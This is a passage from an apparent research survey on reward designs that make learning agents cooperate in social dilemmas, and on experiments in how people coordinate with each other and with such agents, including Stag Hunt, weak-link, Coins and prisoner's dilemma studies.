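$$u_i = \big[(1-\alpha)R_i^{\,\rho} + \alpha R_j^{\,\rho}\big]^{1/\rho}.$$

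At $\rho = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prosocial reward, and lower values penalise inequality more. Wei and colleagues write that inequality stops mattering at $\rho = 0$, but in their formula this happens at $\rho = 1$. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and the agents can earn either 2 each or 4 and 0. At $\rho = 1$ both outcomes are worth 2 to each agent. At $\rho = 0.5$ the equal outcome is still worth 2, but the unequal one is worth 1. Unlike inequity aversion, the formula also prefers 2 each to 1 each. The formula applies to future returns rather than past rewards, so training requires a record of both agents' later rewards.

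Wei and colleagues tested two agents in a version of Cleanup where half of all cleaning attempts failed. With the combined reward ($\alpha = 0.7$, $\rho = 0.2$), the pair earned 0.31 per step, compared with 0.18 for agents that shared one reward, 0.14 for inequity-averse agents and 0.12 for selfish ones. The agents that shared one reward cleaned almost as much in total, but a single agent did all of it. With the combined reward, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, compared with six of ten in the easier version, where cleaning always worked.

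The combined reward also did best in Harvest, though Wei and colleagues report only one random seed for that comparison. When they varied the two parameters in Cleanup, a higher $\alpha$ increased total cleaning, and a lower $\rho$ made rewards and work more equal without much effect on the total. At the highest $\alpha$ they tried, 0.9, equality fell sharply.

### Players with unequal opportunities

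Rewards for equality can mislead agents if some can earn more than others from the same behaviour. Demir and colleagues illustrate this with two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate with each other, the prisoner with the conviction serves six years and the other serves one. If the prisoner with the conviction defects alone, he serves five years and the other serves three, so the gap shrinks from five years to two. An aversion to inequality therefore gives him an extra reason to defect.

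Demir and colleagues correct this by measuring each agent against its own record. They replace the running total $e_i$ with

$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest totals that the agent has had so far. On such a scale, with each prisoner's best sentence at 1 and worst at 0, both score 0.67 for mutual cooperation. If one defects alone, it scores 1 and the other scores 0. The researchers also let a designer give more weight to the social penalty for agents whose actions have larger effects. Finally, agents learn each other's scores only when they are in view of each other, and pass on what they know about agents out of view.

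They tested these changes in a version of Harvest where five agents earned 0.5 per apple, five earned 1.5, and any agent could temporarily remove another. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving because they were always far behind. With social value orientation, they singled out the high earners for removal. Both problems disappeared with the corrected rewards, and both types of agent cooperated more.

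The main comparisons apply all the changes together, so they do not show how much each one contributes. The designer also has to choose the weights by hand. Because the scale depends on an agent's past totals, an agent that others have always kept poor can score as well as a rich one by matching its own low previous best.

### Social preferences without a view of others' rewards

The designs above require agents to know other agents' rewards, or scores based on them. A simulation can supply this information, but agents from different manufacturers may have no reason to reveal it. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, have each agent estimate it instead. Agent $i$ learns a function $f_i$ that predicts its own reward from what it observes, what it does and what it observes next. It then applies this function to another agent's experience:

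$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j').$$

The estimate replaces $j$'s true reward in a prosocial reward, an inequity-averse reward, or a version of social value orientation that weights rewards directly instead of penalising distance from a target angle. The agent must see the others' observations and actions during training. The estimate is accurate only if the same events are equally rewarding for everyone.

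With the best of these designs, groups cooperated in all three games that Mohamed and colleagues tried, including some where ordinary selfish learners did not. In Cleanup, five agents with a prosocial reward based on true rewards picked the most apples, about 1,530 per episode. But the poorest agent got nothing, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards picked about 12 per cent fewer apples but divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

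The agents with estimated rewards also picked more apples than inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards. In this comparison, however, only the agents with estimates predicted each player's future reward, which kept an agent that was cleaning from seeming poorer than it would soon be. The result therefore does not show that ignorance of the true rewards helps.

The predictions became harmful when agents could see only part of the map, and inequity-averse agents stopped cooperating. It was more reliable to use the estimates to adjust how strongly the agent learned from each action than to add them to its reward. Agents with true rewards still collected the most in Harvest. When two of the five agents in Cleanup valued apples twice as much as the others, the estimates were wrong for some pairs. The agents still cooperated, and they divided the rewards more equally than agents with true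 rewards did.

### Shaping that keeps the same equilibria

The designs so far change the payoffs that agents learn from, so they can add or remove equilibria. Potential-based shaping, which Babes and colleagues used to encourage cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, keeps the same Nash equilibria, good and bad, because its bonuses, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, leave each agent's best responses unchanged. In a game with a fixed number of steps, this holds only if the designer gives every final state the same potential, because the final state's potential does not cancel when the bonuses are summed.

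Shaping can still affect which equilibrium agents reach. Suppose two agents repeat the Stag Hunt with $g = -2$, remember the last round, and have a discount factor of 0.9. Hunting together forever is worth 20 to each, and foraging forever is worth 10. A designer assigns a potential of 20 to the state that follows a joint hunt and 10 to every other state. In the first rounds, hunting then looks better to a Q-learner whose estimates all start at zero if its partner hunts with probability above $3/13$, or about 0.23. Without shaping, the threshold is 0.75.

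As in the prisoner's dilemma, this advantage is temporary, and it may disappear before a slow partner has learned to hunt.

### The designs compared

"Untested" means that every agent in the main experiments had the same kind of training reward.

| Design | Does it change the equilibria? | Can one agent adopt it alone? | Can others exploit it? | What must be measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial reward | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a social dilemma or if the partner does not adapt | Others' rewards |
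| Binding transfers | Yes | One agent can pay alone, but mutual cooperation may need all to pay | Not by defecting, if everyone pays enough and the contract holds | Rewards of everyone who pays |
| Teams and credo | Yes | No, a team needs other members | Yes, one team can live off another's work | Teammates' rewards, and the group average if used |
| Inequity aversion: guilt | Yes, but mutual defection can remain | Yes, but it works only if most of the group has it | Probably | Everyone's running total |
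| Inequity aversion: envy | Yes, if agents can punish | Yes, one in five was enough in Harvest | Less easily, but fines are costly | Everyone's running total |
| Target angle | Yes | Yes, but mainly tested in whole populations | Yes, if the target is high | Everyone's rewards |
| Altruism with fairness | Yes | Untested | Untested | Both agents' future returns |
| Fairness relative to own record | Yes | Untested | Untested | Scores of visible agents, and reports about the rest |
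| Estimated rewards | Yes | Untested | Untested | Others' observations and actions during training |
| Potential-based shaping | No | Yes | No more than a selfish learner, once learning is complete | The state of the game |

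## How do people coordinate with each other in these games?

Designers can't set a person's preferences as they set an agent's training reward, so we need to know how people play these games with each other before we can judge how well a learning agent does with a human partner. People usually cooperated more than Q-learners did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the Stag Hunt and similar games, where the best outcome is already an equilibrium, people's success depends heavily on the size of the group and on what they expect of each other.

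### Weak-link games

Peysakhovich and Lerer's five agents coordinated poorly in the weak-link game, where the lowest effort in the group limits everyone's benefit. Large groups of people fail in it too, as van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Their groups consisted of 14 to 16 students, who each chose an effort from 1 to 7 in every round. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives the payoff to student $i$ in dollars:

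$$0.60 + 0.20 \min_j e_j - 0.10\, e_i.$$

Each student earned \$1.30 if everyone chose 7 and \$0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned \$0.10. The students could not talk, and after each round they usually learned only the lowest effort in the group.

First choices varied widely, but effort then fell quickly, and within ten rounds 72 per cent of the students were choosing 1. The experimenters next removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 could never lose money. In the first round without the cost, 84 per cent chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 per cent did. When the cost returned, 84 per cent dropped to 1 within five rounds. The students evidently understood the payoffs, but several rounds of nearly unanimous high effort did not give them enough confidence to continue once effort was costly again.

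With these payoffs, raising effort by one level is worthwhile only if it is more likely than not that everyone else has chosen a higher level. In a pair, this depends on only one other person, but in a group of 15 whose members choose independently, each of the other 14 must be at least 95 per cent likely to choose a higher level.

Students did much better in the same game when they kept the same partner. In fixed pairs, 90 per cent of the students reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices drifted without a clear trend. Crawford suggests that only students in fixed pairs tried to influence what their partner would do later.

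Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected the results of several such experiments. The table shows how often the lowest effort in the fifth round was 7 or 1:

| People in the group | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
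| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Weber then tried to build large groups that coordinate well by starting with pairs and adding people slowly, nearly always one at a time, until there were 12. In nine sessions, everyone knew that the newcomers had seen the lowest effort in every earlier round. When these groups reached 12 members, the lowest effort was still 7 in three of them and 3 or 5 in two more, but it had fallen to 1 in the other four. In three further sessions, the newcomers knew nothing about the earlier rounds, and the lowest effort was 1 in all three groups by the time they had eight members. It also ended at 1 in five groups that started with 12 people.

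The payoffs were the same throughout, so the difference came from what the players could expect of each other. But there were few groups, and with each group counted as one observation, the advantage of the informed groups over those that started with 12 people is significant only at the 10 per cent level in a one-sided test.

### The belief threshold in Stag Hunts

In a two-player Stag Hunt, hunting is worthwhile if the partner is at least $p^*$ likely to hunt. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) tested how well this threshold predicts what people do. They reanalysed eight earlier experiments with 970 participants and ran a new one, in which people played 16 Stag Hunts side by side in each of 15 rounds. Participants never met the same partner twice, and the screen labelled the actions "1" and "2".

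In all 16 games, mutual hunting paid 90 points to each player and mutual foraging paid 60. The researchers varied the payoff $c$ for foraging beside a hunter and the payoff $g$ for hunting alone. The table gives the share of the 70 people in the main treatment who hunted in seven of the games. (In the games where $c$ is below 60, a forager prefers the partner to forage too, which Peysakhovich and Lerer's definition excludes, but the formula for the threshold is the same.)

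| $c$ | $g$ | Threshold $p^*$ | Hunted in round 1 | Hunted in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 30 | 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.43 | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

People hunted less when the threshold was higher, and the effect grew with experience. Risk dominance alone is a poor predictor of whether people hunt. Hunting is risk-dominant in the first four games, yet in the fourth only 40 per cent of players were still hunting at the end. In the third, one session ended with more than 90 per cent hunting and another with less than 20 per cent.

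The game with a threshold of 0.80 is an exception to the pattern, with half the players still hunting after 15 rounds. This is probably because a lone hunter in that game loses only 20 points, less than the 30 each player would gain if both switched from foraging to hunting. The threshold does not measure how these two amounts compare.

Three of the earlier experiments used payoffs equivalent to the Stag Hunt with $g = -2$, where the threshold is 0.75. In these, 60 per cent of people hunted in the first round and 56 per cent in the eighth. Results varied widely between sessions, and by the eighth round everyone hunted in at least one of the eight sessions and nobody did in at least one other. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues trained pairs of selfish deep Q-learners on this game, and about a quarter of the pairs learned to hunt. This result is not strictly comparable with the human ones, because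 the people changed partners and had far less practice.

People also start differently from untrained softmax agents, which choose each action about half the time. Averaged over the 16 games, 61 per cent of people hunted in the first round, and even at a threshold of 0.91 two in five did. By the last round, the average had fallen to 51 per cent.

The setting matters as well as the payoffs. When Dal Bó and colleagues gave participants only one of the games, those participants hunted much more than people who played all 16 at once. When that one game had a threshold of 0.62, hunting became more common with experience instead of dying out. Adding three more actions to the game did not remove this difference, so the number of options in a single game is probably not the cause. Attitudes to risk do not seem to explain the results either. Another group earned points that counted as chances of winning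 a fixed prize, which in theory makes even cautious people maximise their expected points. By the last round, this group behaved like the main group.

Some personal traits predict who hunts. *Patience, cognitive skill and coordination in the repeated stag hunt* (Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel, 2010) found that more patient pairs were more likely to hunt together, while cognitive ability and risk aversion made no difference. According to *Coordination and Cooperation*, people who hunt in a Stag Hunt are also more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games. The paper attributes both behaviors to a greater tolerance for uncertainty about what others will do.

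### Working out whether a partner means to cooperate

Cooperating on a grid takes a series of moves, so a player has to infer a partner's intention from several steps and also find a route that suits both. In *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016) built a model of how people do this and tested it on grid games with the rules that Munoz de Cote and Littman had used. Each player moves a coloured circle towards a goal of the same colour. A player loses 1 point for every attempted move and none for waiting, and earns 10 for reaching the goal. The round ends as soon as either player arrives, so both can earn the 10 points only by arriving on the same turn.

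In one example, the players see only a grid and a few squares, but the payoffs create a social dilemma. If both players go round the sides, they earn 7 each. If one cuts through the middle while the other goes round, the first earns 8 and the other gets −1. If both head for the middle, they collide and only one of them scores, so each averages 4.

A player in the model can plan in two ways. In cooperative mode, it imagines a single mind that controls both players and maximises

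$$U_G = w\,U_1 + (1-w)\,U_2.$$

The player works out the best joint plan for this imaginary mind and carries out its own part. With $w = 1/2$, the rewards are weighted as in a fully prosocial reward, but the planning is different. In the Stag Hunt with $g = -2$, a fully prosocial agent hunts only if it has some confidence that its partner will too, whereas the imaginary mind chooses both actions and always has both players hunt. In competitive mode, the player instead looks for the best response to a partner who heads for the goal as if nobody else were there.

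After each round, the player uses Bayes' rule to infer which mode the partner was in:

$$P(\text{mode} \mid \text{moves}) \propto P(\text{moves} \mid \text{mode})\,P(\text{mode}).$$

Suppose the player thinks the partner is equally likely to be cooperating or competing, then sees the partner make a detour that has probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The player's belief that the partner is cooperating rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second detour would raise it to 0.94. The player can then reciprocate, for example by cooperating if the partner seems to have cooperated. If both players score in a social dilemma, that is strong evidence that both meant to cooperate, whereas in a coordination game it may have been luck.

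Two players who each plan as if the pair were a single agent can still choose different plans when several are equally good. If they must circle an obstacle in the same direction, for example, each can simulate the joint plan perfectly and they may still choose opposite directions. The model therefore gives extra value to joint actions that the pair has used before. When one player must take a longer route and earn 7 while the other waits and earns 9, the model estimates from past rounds whose payoff the pair has favoured and adjusts $w$ to match. A player who has given way once becomes more likely to do so again, even on a new map.

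Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited about 50 pairs online for each of four games, two coordination games and two social dilemmas. Each pair played one game for 30 rounds without knowing how many there would be. Some pairs settled on a cooperative plan in every game, but more did so in the coordination games. The table gives the correlation between each pair's actual rate of joint success and the rate that the model predicted:

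| Game | Full model | Competitive mode only | Cooperative mode only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Coordination game 2 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Social dilemma 1 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Social dilemma 2 | 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

The full model did far better than either mode alone in the social dilemmas, where pairs differ most in what they intend. The correlations near 1 are less impressive than they look, because the model predicted each round from all of the pair's earlier rounds, and pairs tend to repeat their earlier behavior.

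### Norms that carry over to a new map

In the same year Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games*, studied how pairs settle on a convention when their interests do not conflict. They describe a norm as a bonus that everyone in the group adds to their own reward and expects the others to add too:

$$R_i(s) = R_i^{\text{own}}(s) + \theta \cdot \Phi(s).$$

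Here $\Phi(s)$ lists features of the state, such as whether a player is above the row of its goal, and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. After every round, each player looks for the weights that best explain the group's actions so far. Both players see the same history and reason the same way, so they arrive at the same norm without discussing it.

The first experiment tested this against a player who only predicts the partner's next move and chooses the best response. Two people started at opposite ends of a corridor three rows wide and had to swap ends, arriving at the same time. They could pass each other in any two different rows. After a successful pass, norm learners keep to the same rows, but best responders may not. Suppose one best responder has just passed through the middle and the other along the top. The first expects its partner to take the top row again, so the middle and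 bottom rows look equally good to it. The second is equally undecided between the top and the bottom. If both choose at random, they repeat their success with probability 1/4, find another way to pass with probability 1/2, and collide in the bottom row with probability 1/4.

Of the 24 pairs with usable data, 23 succeeded in more than half of their 20 rounds, averaging 17.5 successes. People changed rows in only 14 per cent of rounds, about as often as the simulated norm learners and much less often than the best responders. Their number of collisions was between those of the two models. However, a best responder that repeats its last choice whenever two options look equally good would also rarely change rows, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out this explanation.

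The second experiment gives better evidence that people learn something more general than a sequence of moves. After ten rounds on one map, 42 pairs played ten more on another, where walls forced them to take a different route. The rows they had used on the first map predicted the ones they used on the second. A mixture of two models matched their choices most closely, one describing positions relative to the goal (79 per cent) and the other relative to the entrances (21 per cent). A model that described players' positions relative to each other contributed nothing.

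### Keeping to one target

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model infers whether a partner is cooperating. Even people who all want to cooperate may have to agree on what to do. *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in a real-time game with three hunters and one, two or four stags. The stags were faster than the hunters, so the hunters needed to chase the same one. Whenever any hunter touched a stag, all three received a point. Eleven groups of three students played 20 trials with each number of stags, without communicating.

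The researchers compared the students with two kinds of artificial team. The reward-sharing team consisted of agents trained with MADDPG on a common reward, separately for each number of stags. In the joint-commitment team, each hunter assigns every stag a probability of being the one "we" are chasing. It picks a stag at random according to these probabilities, plans how all three hunters should chase it, and makes its own move. It then observes what all three did and raises the probability of any stag that would explain those moves. This model assumes from the start that everyone is cooperating.

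As the number of stags grew, the reward-sharing team earned steadily less and the joint-commitment team earned about the same. People earned significantly more with four stags than with one or two. With two or four stags, people also had the highest share of catches in which a hunter stayed in contact for at least three time steps, followed by the joint-commitment team and then the reward-sharing team, although nobody had asked for long contact.

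Both teams trained on the same kind of common reward, so the reward itself did not cause the failure. The joint-commitment team had learned to chase with a single stag, then reused that skill and inferred the target separately, while the reward-sharing team had to learn to chase and to choose a target at the same time. The comparison shows that a common reward did not teach these agents to agree on a target. Independent learners have similar difficulties with a common reward. A better training method might have taught the agents to agree.

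People also commit less rigidly than the joint-commitment model. With two stags, their catches were spread more evenly over the stags than the model's, though less evenly than the reward-sharing team's. Tang, Gong and colleagues suggest that when two hunters had a stag under control, the third sometimes went after another, which would explain why people gained from having four stags. Their results for four stags are unclear on this point, because the reward-sharing team concentrated most on particular stags according to their statistics, but they describe it in their discussion as the least consistent.

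The study also tested mixed teams of people and models, but only in simulation. The researchers took recordings of human games and replaced one hunter with a model, while the other hunters repeated their recorded movements. The joint-commitment model's choice of stags matched the original human team's much more closely than the reward-sharing model's. Since the recorded people could not react to their new partner, the result shows that the model can follow a human team's choice of target, but not that people could coordinate with it.

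### What people give up for fairness and simplicity

Hunters who share every point equally have no reason to argue about how to divide the reward. Yu and Thompson (2024), in *People balance joint reward, fairness and complexity to develop social norms*, gave pairs a game in which the cheapest arrangement could be unequal. Two people chose parking spaces at the same time, for 12 rounds, in a car park with two orange and two purple spaces. They paid a discounted price if they parked in the same colour zone and a high price if they chose the same space. Yu and Thompson compared three versions, with 144 pairs in total:

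| Version | Prices if both park in orange | Prices if both park in purple |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 10 | 8 and 13 |
| 2 | 10 and 10 | 1 and 13 |
| 3 | 10 and 10 | 8 and 1 |

In version 1, almost all pairs settled on one orange space each, which was the fairest and cheapest arrangement. In version 2, this arrangement was still the most common, but its share fell by 46 percentage points, and many pairs found no stable arrangement. Parking in purple would have lowered the total price from 20 to 14, and taking turns in the cheap space would have made it fair. In version 3, where purple cost only 9 in total and the gap between the two prices was smaller, the most common arrangement was for each person to keep one purple space. Few pairs took turns in any version.

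Yu and Thompson explain this by scoring each joint plan on its joint reward and fairness, minus a penalty for complexity. A plan's complexity is the number of operations in the shortest program that generates it. Always using the same two spaces takes one operation, and alternating takes two. The fitted weights were 1.43 for joint reward and 0.22 for fairness, with the weight for complexity fixed at 0.33. Compared with a fixed arrangement, alternating therefore lowers the score by 0.33 for complexity and raises it by at most 0.22 for fairness. If the total reward is the same, the fitted model scores the fixed arrangement higher, even when it leaves one person permanently better off.

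The weights show that joint reward counted most, but complexity matters more than its weight suggests. The reward and fairness scores run from 0 to 1, while a four-round plan can take up to three operations, so the most complex plan loses a full point. The model matched the observed mix of arrangements much better than versions with no complexity penalty or with only that penalty. It does not describe how people change their behaviour as they play. Before the game, participants wrote down how they would ideally play, and these descriptions partly predicted what pairs did. For each of the three main arrangements, a pair's use of it was 27 or 28 percentage points higher for each partner who had described it in advance.

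People also give up some of their own reward when they can watch each other and change their minds at any moment. Lewen, Ivanov and colleagues (2025, *Continuous dynamics of cooperation and competition in social decision-making*) seated pairs face to face across a transparent screen, where each person moved a cursor to collect targets. One target at a time was worth 7 cents to whoever reached it first. Two others paid only if both people collected them together, giving 5 cents to one person and 2 to the other. After each collection, the pair had to choose again.

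Every target in Lewen and colleagues' game was worth 7 cents in total, so cooperation could raise a pair's joint earnings only by saving time. The faster player in a pair earned less by cooperating than they could have by competing. According to the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization's *How coordination emerges during real-time social interaction* (2025), many faster players cooperated anyway. Each of the 58 pairs settled into cooperating, competing or a lasting mixture of the two. The researchers could accurately predict players' choices from their paths, small cues in their movements and their recent decisions.

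An agent that expects its human partner to maximise their own score would wrongly predict that these faster players compete. If it instead expects the partner to maximise the summed score, it would wrongly predict that most pairs in version 2 of the parking game choose purple. Adding a fixed weight for fairness would not be enough, because some groups hunted every time and others never hunted under the same payoffs. The agent also has to learn what its particular partner expects and which arrangements the pair has already used. In cooking games, partners also have personal preferences that the score does not measure.

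## What happens when a person plays a learning agent with different interests?

The Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma trained for at least 100 million rounds, but a person will play perhaps fifty. An agent playing a person therefore has very little time to learn about them. If the two also have different interests, the agent has to discourage the person from exploiting it and still give them a reason to cooperate.

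### Choosing among ready-made strategies

In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues looked for an algorithm that could do this in any repeated game between two players. They first compared 25 existing algorithms across the 144 types of game in which each player has two actions and never ranks two outcomes equally. The algorithms played each other for 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, and the researchers ranked them on six measures, including average payoff and the worst result against any partner. An algorithm called S++ came first or second on every measure at every game length. Q-learning ranked between fourth and seventh in the longest games, but between 17th and 20th in the shorter ones. Generous versions of tit-for-tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the full set of games.

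Before play begins, S++ uses the rules of the game to compute a set of complete strategies, which Crandall and colleagues call experts. During play, it learns which expert to follow rather than the value of single actions. To find agreements that the players might reach, it computes what a single planner controlling both players would do to maximise a prosocial reward, with weight $\omega$ on the payoff of S++ and $1-\omega$ on its partner's. S++ uses this reward only to find candidate plans and judges them by its own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the plan for $\omega = 0.5$ gives each player 3, the plan for $\omega = 0.9$ gives S++ 5 and its partner 0, and the plan for $\omega = 0.1$ does the reverse. S++ also considers alternating between two plans, such as taking turns to defect alone, which gives each player an average of 2.5.

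The version that played with people had 13 experts. Five carry out their part of an agreement whatever happens, and five more do the same but punish a partner who breaks it. Punishment continues until the partner has earned less than it would have by keeping the agreement. In this prisoner's dilemma, a partner who breaks an agreement to cooperate earns 5 points instead of 3. After one round of punishment, it has 6 points from two rounds, the same as if it had kept the agreement, so the punishment has to last two rounds. The other three experts include a reinforcement learner that looks for the best response to the partner's behavior.

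S++ chooses between experts with the help of an aspiration level $L$, the average payoff per round that it currently aims for. It considers only experts whose potential payoff is at least $L$. After following one of them for $m$ rounds and earning $R$ per round on average, it updates the level:

$$L \leftarrow \lambda^m L + (1-\lambda^m)\,R,$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the expert has met the aspiration, S++ keeps it, and otherwise it starts to try others. Suppose $L$ begins at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and $\lambda^m = 0.9$. If both players defect and earn 1, the level falls to 2.8, then 2.62, then 2.46. At that point S++ will also accept an agreement to take turns. If the level keeps falling, however, S++ may settle for much less than it could have had.

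S++ learned to cooperate with a copy of itself within relatively few rounds. Crandall and colleagues then paired it with people in four repeated games of at least 50 rounds each, and the person and the algorithm cooperated with each other in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. People did not cooperate consistently with each other in these games either.

### Adding messages

People often arrange cooperation through cheap talk, which consists of non-binding messages that don't themselves change the payoffs. Crandall and colleagues added cheap talk to S++ and named the result S#. At the start of each round, both players pick messages from a fixed list, and neither sees the other's messages until both have sent theirs.

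Each expert follows a plan that can be described in ordinary language, so S# can generate messages that match what it is about to do. An expert that offers mutual cooperation first proposes it and threatens to punish the partner for refusing. Depending on what the partner then does, the expert sends messages to praise the partner, complain, or announce a punishment or its end. S# stops sending messages if its partner keeps ignoring its proposals.

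If the partner sends a message proposing a plan, S# narrows its choice to experts that fit the proposal and meet the aspiration level. A partner could exploit this by proposing cooperation and then defecting, so S# gives less weight to proposals from a partner who has broken earlier ones.

Crandall and colleagues tested versions of S# in three studies, in which 220 participants played 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 people played the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated even more often, and without messages they still cooperated about as often as two people who could exchange them.

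Participants rated S# about as intelligent and clear as human partners, and the study found no significant difference in how often they judged each to be human. Yet S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise.

Pairs of people did worse than pairs of S# partly because they often abandoned cooperation that was working, which nearly always left them worse off, and because many broke their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that people who did neither would have cooperated with each other almost as often as two copies of S#. This estimate holds the rest of their behavior fixed, although it would probably change too if partners could rely on each other's promises.

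The evidence for games with several steps per round is thinner. In the Block Game, two players alternate picking from nine blocks until each has three, and over many rounds they do best by taking turns getting the best set. An early version of S#, which ignored its partners' messages, earned substantially more with human partners when it could send its own. People played with some version of S# in five games altogether, all with two players, full information and payoffs that stayed the same every round. S# also knew those payoffs in advance, whereas an independent learner has to discover them. The final study had no Stag Hunt, so it doesn't show whether messages from an algorithm can move people from a safe equilibrium to a better one.

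### A shared reward tested on people

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) tested how people respond to agents trained on a shared reward. They used the game Coins, in which two players of different colours move around a small grid and pick up coins in either colour. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Each player therefore gains by taking every coin, although both do better if each takes only their own colour.

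The researchers trained neural-network agents in self-play, with one of two rewards. The selfish agents learned only from their own points, while the prosocial agents gave equal weight to both players' points. The researchers set these weights with a social value orientation angle, but without a penalty for missing a target. Taking the partner's coin changes the total by $1 - 2 = -1$, so the prosocial agents learned to leave those coins alone. The selfish agents never learned to do this, and half the coins they took added 1 to the total while the other half subtracted 1, which kept their combined score near zero throughout training.

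Each kind of agent also had a clumsy version, in which random moves replaced half of its chosen moves. This let McKee and colleagues vary skill separately from motive. They asked participants how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent each agent seemed, and combined the answers into one rating for warmth and one for competence.

In Study 1, each of 101 participants played twelve one-minute episodes, three with each of the four agents, earning 10 cents a point. After every second episode, they said which of the last two agents they preferred. Study 2 repeated this with 99 people and added 2 points to both players' rewards for every coin taken, so that nobody could lose points. A player who took the other's coin now got 3 points, and the other got none. McKee and colleagues write that this preserves the dilemma, but that is true only if the coin's owner would otherwise have picked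 it up.

In Study 3, which kept the rewards of Study 2, each of 301 people played one episode with a single agent and rated it. They then chose whether to play another episode with the same agent or alone. This choice affected what they would do and earn next, so it is better evidence than a stated preference.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth of prosocial agents | 2.52 | 2.48 | 2.14 |
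| Warmth of selfish agents | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Competence of steady agents | 2.53 | 2.49 | 2.75 |
| Competence of clumsy agents | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Odds ratio for one more point of warmth | 2.23 | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| Odds ratio for one more point of competence | 0.78 | 0.81 | no significant effect |
| Variation in preferences explained by own score | 36% | 21% | 10% |
| Variation explained by the two ratings | 44% | 50% | 24% |

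In Study 3, each extra point in an agent's warmth rating multiplied the odds of a participant choosing it again by 2.10, which would raise an even chance to 68 per cent. Participants' own scores also predicted their choices, but less well than their ratings of the agent did. Warmth still had an effect among people with the same score, so participants were not simply choosing whichever agent had earned them the most.

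In the first two studies, participants preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, probably because it took fewer of their coins. For a given level of warmth, they liked an agent less if it seemed more competent. McKee and colleagues had not expected this effect, and it disappeared when people chose whether to play again.

A shared reward therefore changed how people judged an agent and made them more willing to continue with it. The agents had finished learning before they played with any participants, and nobody played with the same agent for more than three minutes. The analysis does not compare how many coins people took from the different agents. The studies do not show whether prosocial agents lead people to cooperate more, or whether an agent that kept learning from people would keep behaving prosocially.

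### Do people return an agent's cooperation?

Some participants in Coins took advantage of the prosocial agents and regretted it. One wrote that they stole coins from a clumsy agent "because it was easy" and felt bad about it. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), however, cites a 2021 study of one-shot games by Karpus and colleagues in which participants felt less guilty about exploiting an AI partner than a human one. They also cooperated less with the AI, although they expected it to be as cooperative as a person.

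Low cooperation in a single round might come from distrust. A partner that reliably cooperates over many rounds gives a clearer test, and *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) provides one. Its 1,847 participants, recruited online, played ten repeated prisoner's dilemma games against other people, an algorithm that imitated people or a reinforcement learner trained to maximise its own payoff. They knew which kind of partner they had. Two cooperators earned 90 each, two defectors earned 40 each, and a lone defector earned 120 while the cooperator got nothing.

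The chance of another round was 0.4, 0.55 or 0.85. Cooperation becomes risk-dominant in this game at 0.583, by the threshold used earlier for grim trigger. In the first round, the reinforcement learner always defected at the two lower values and always cooperated at 0.85. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round, excluding their first three games.

| Chance of another round | Human partner | Imitating algorithm | Payoff-maximising learner |
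|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% |

In the last row, people cooperated least with the learner, the only partner that always opened by cooperating. They averaged 87 points per round against it, compared with 70 against other people, while the learner averaged 56. The two players' payoffs differ only when one defects alone, and then by 120 points. The 31-point gap therefore means people defected alone in about 26 more rounds per hundred than the learner did. Over the whole game, many people exploited the learner's cooperation instead of returning it.

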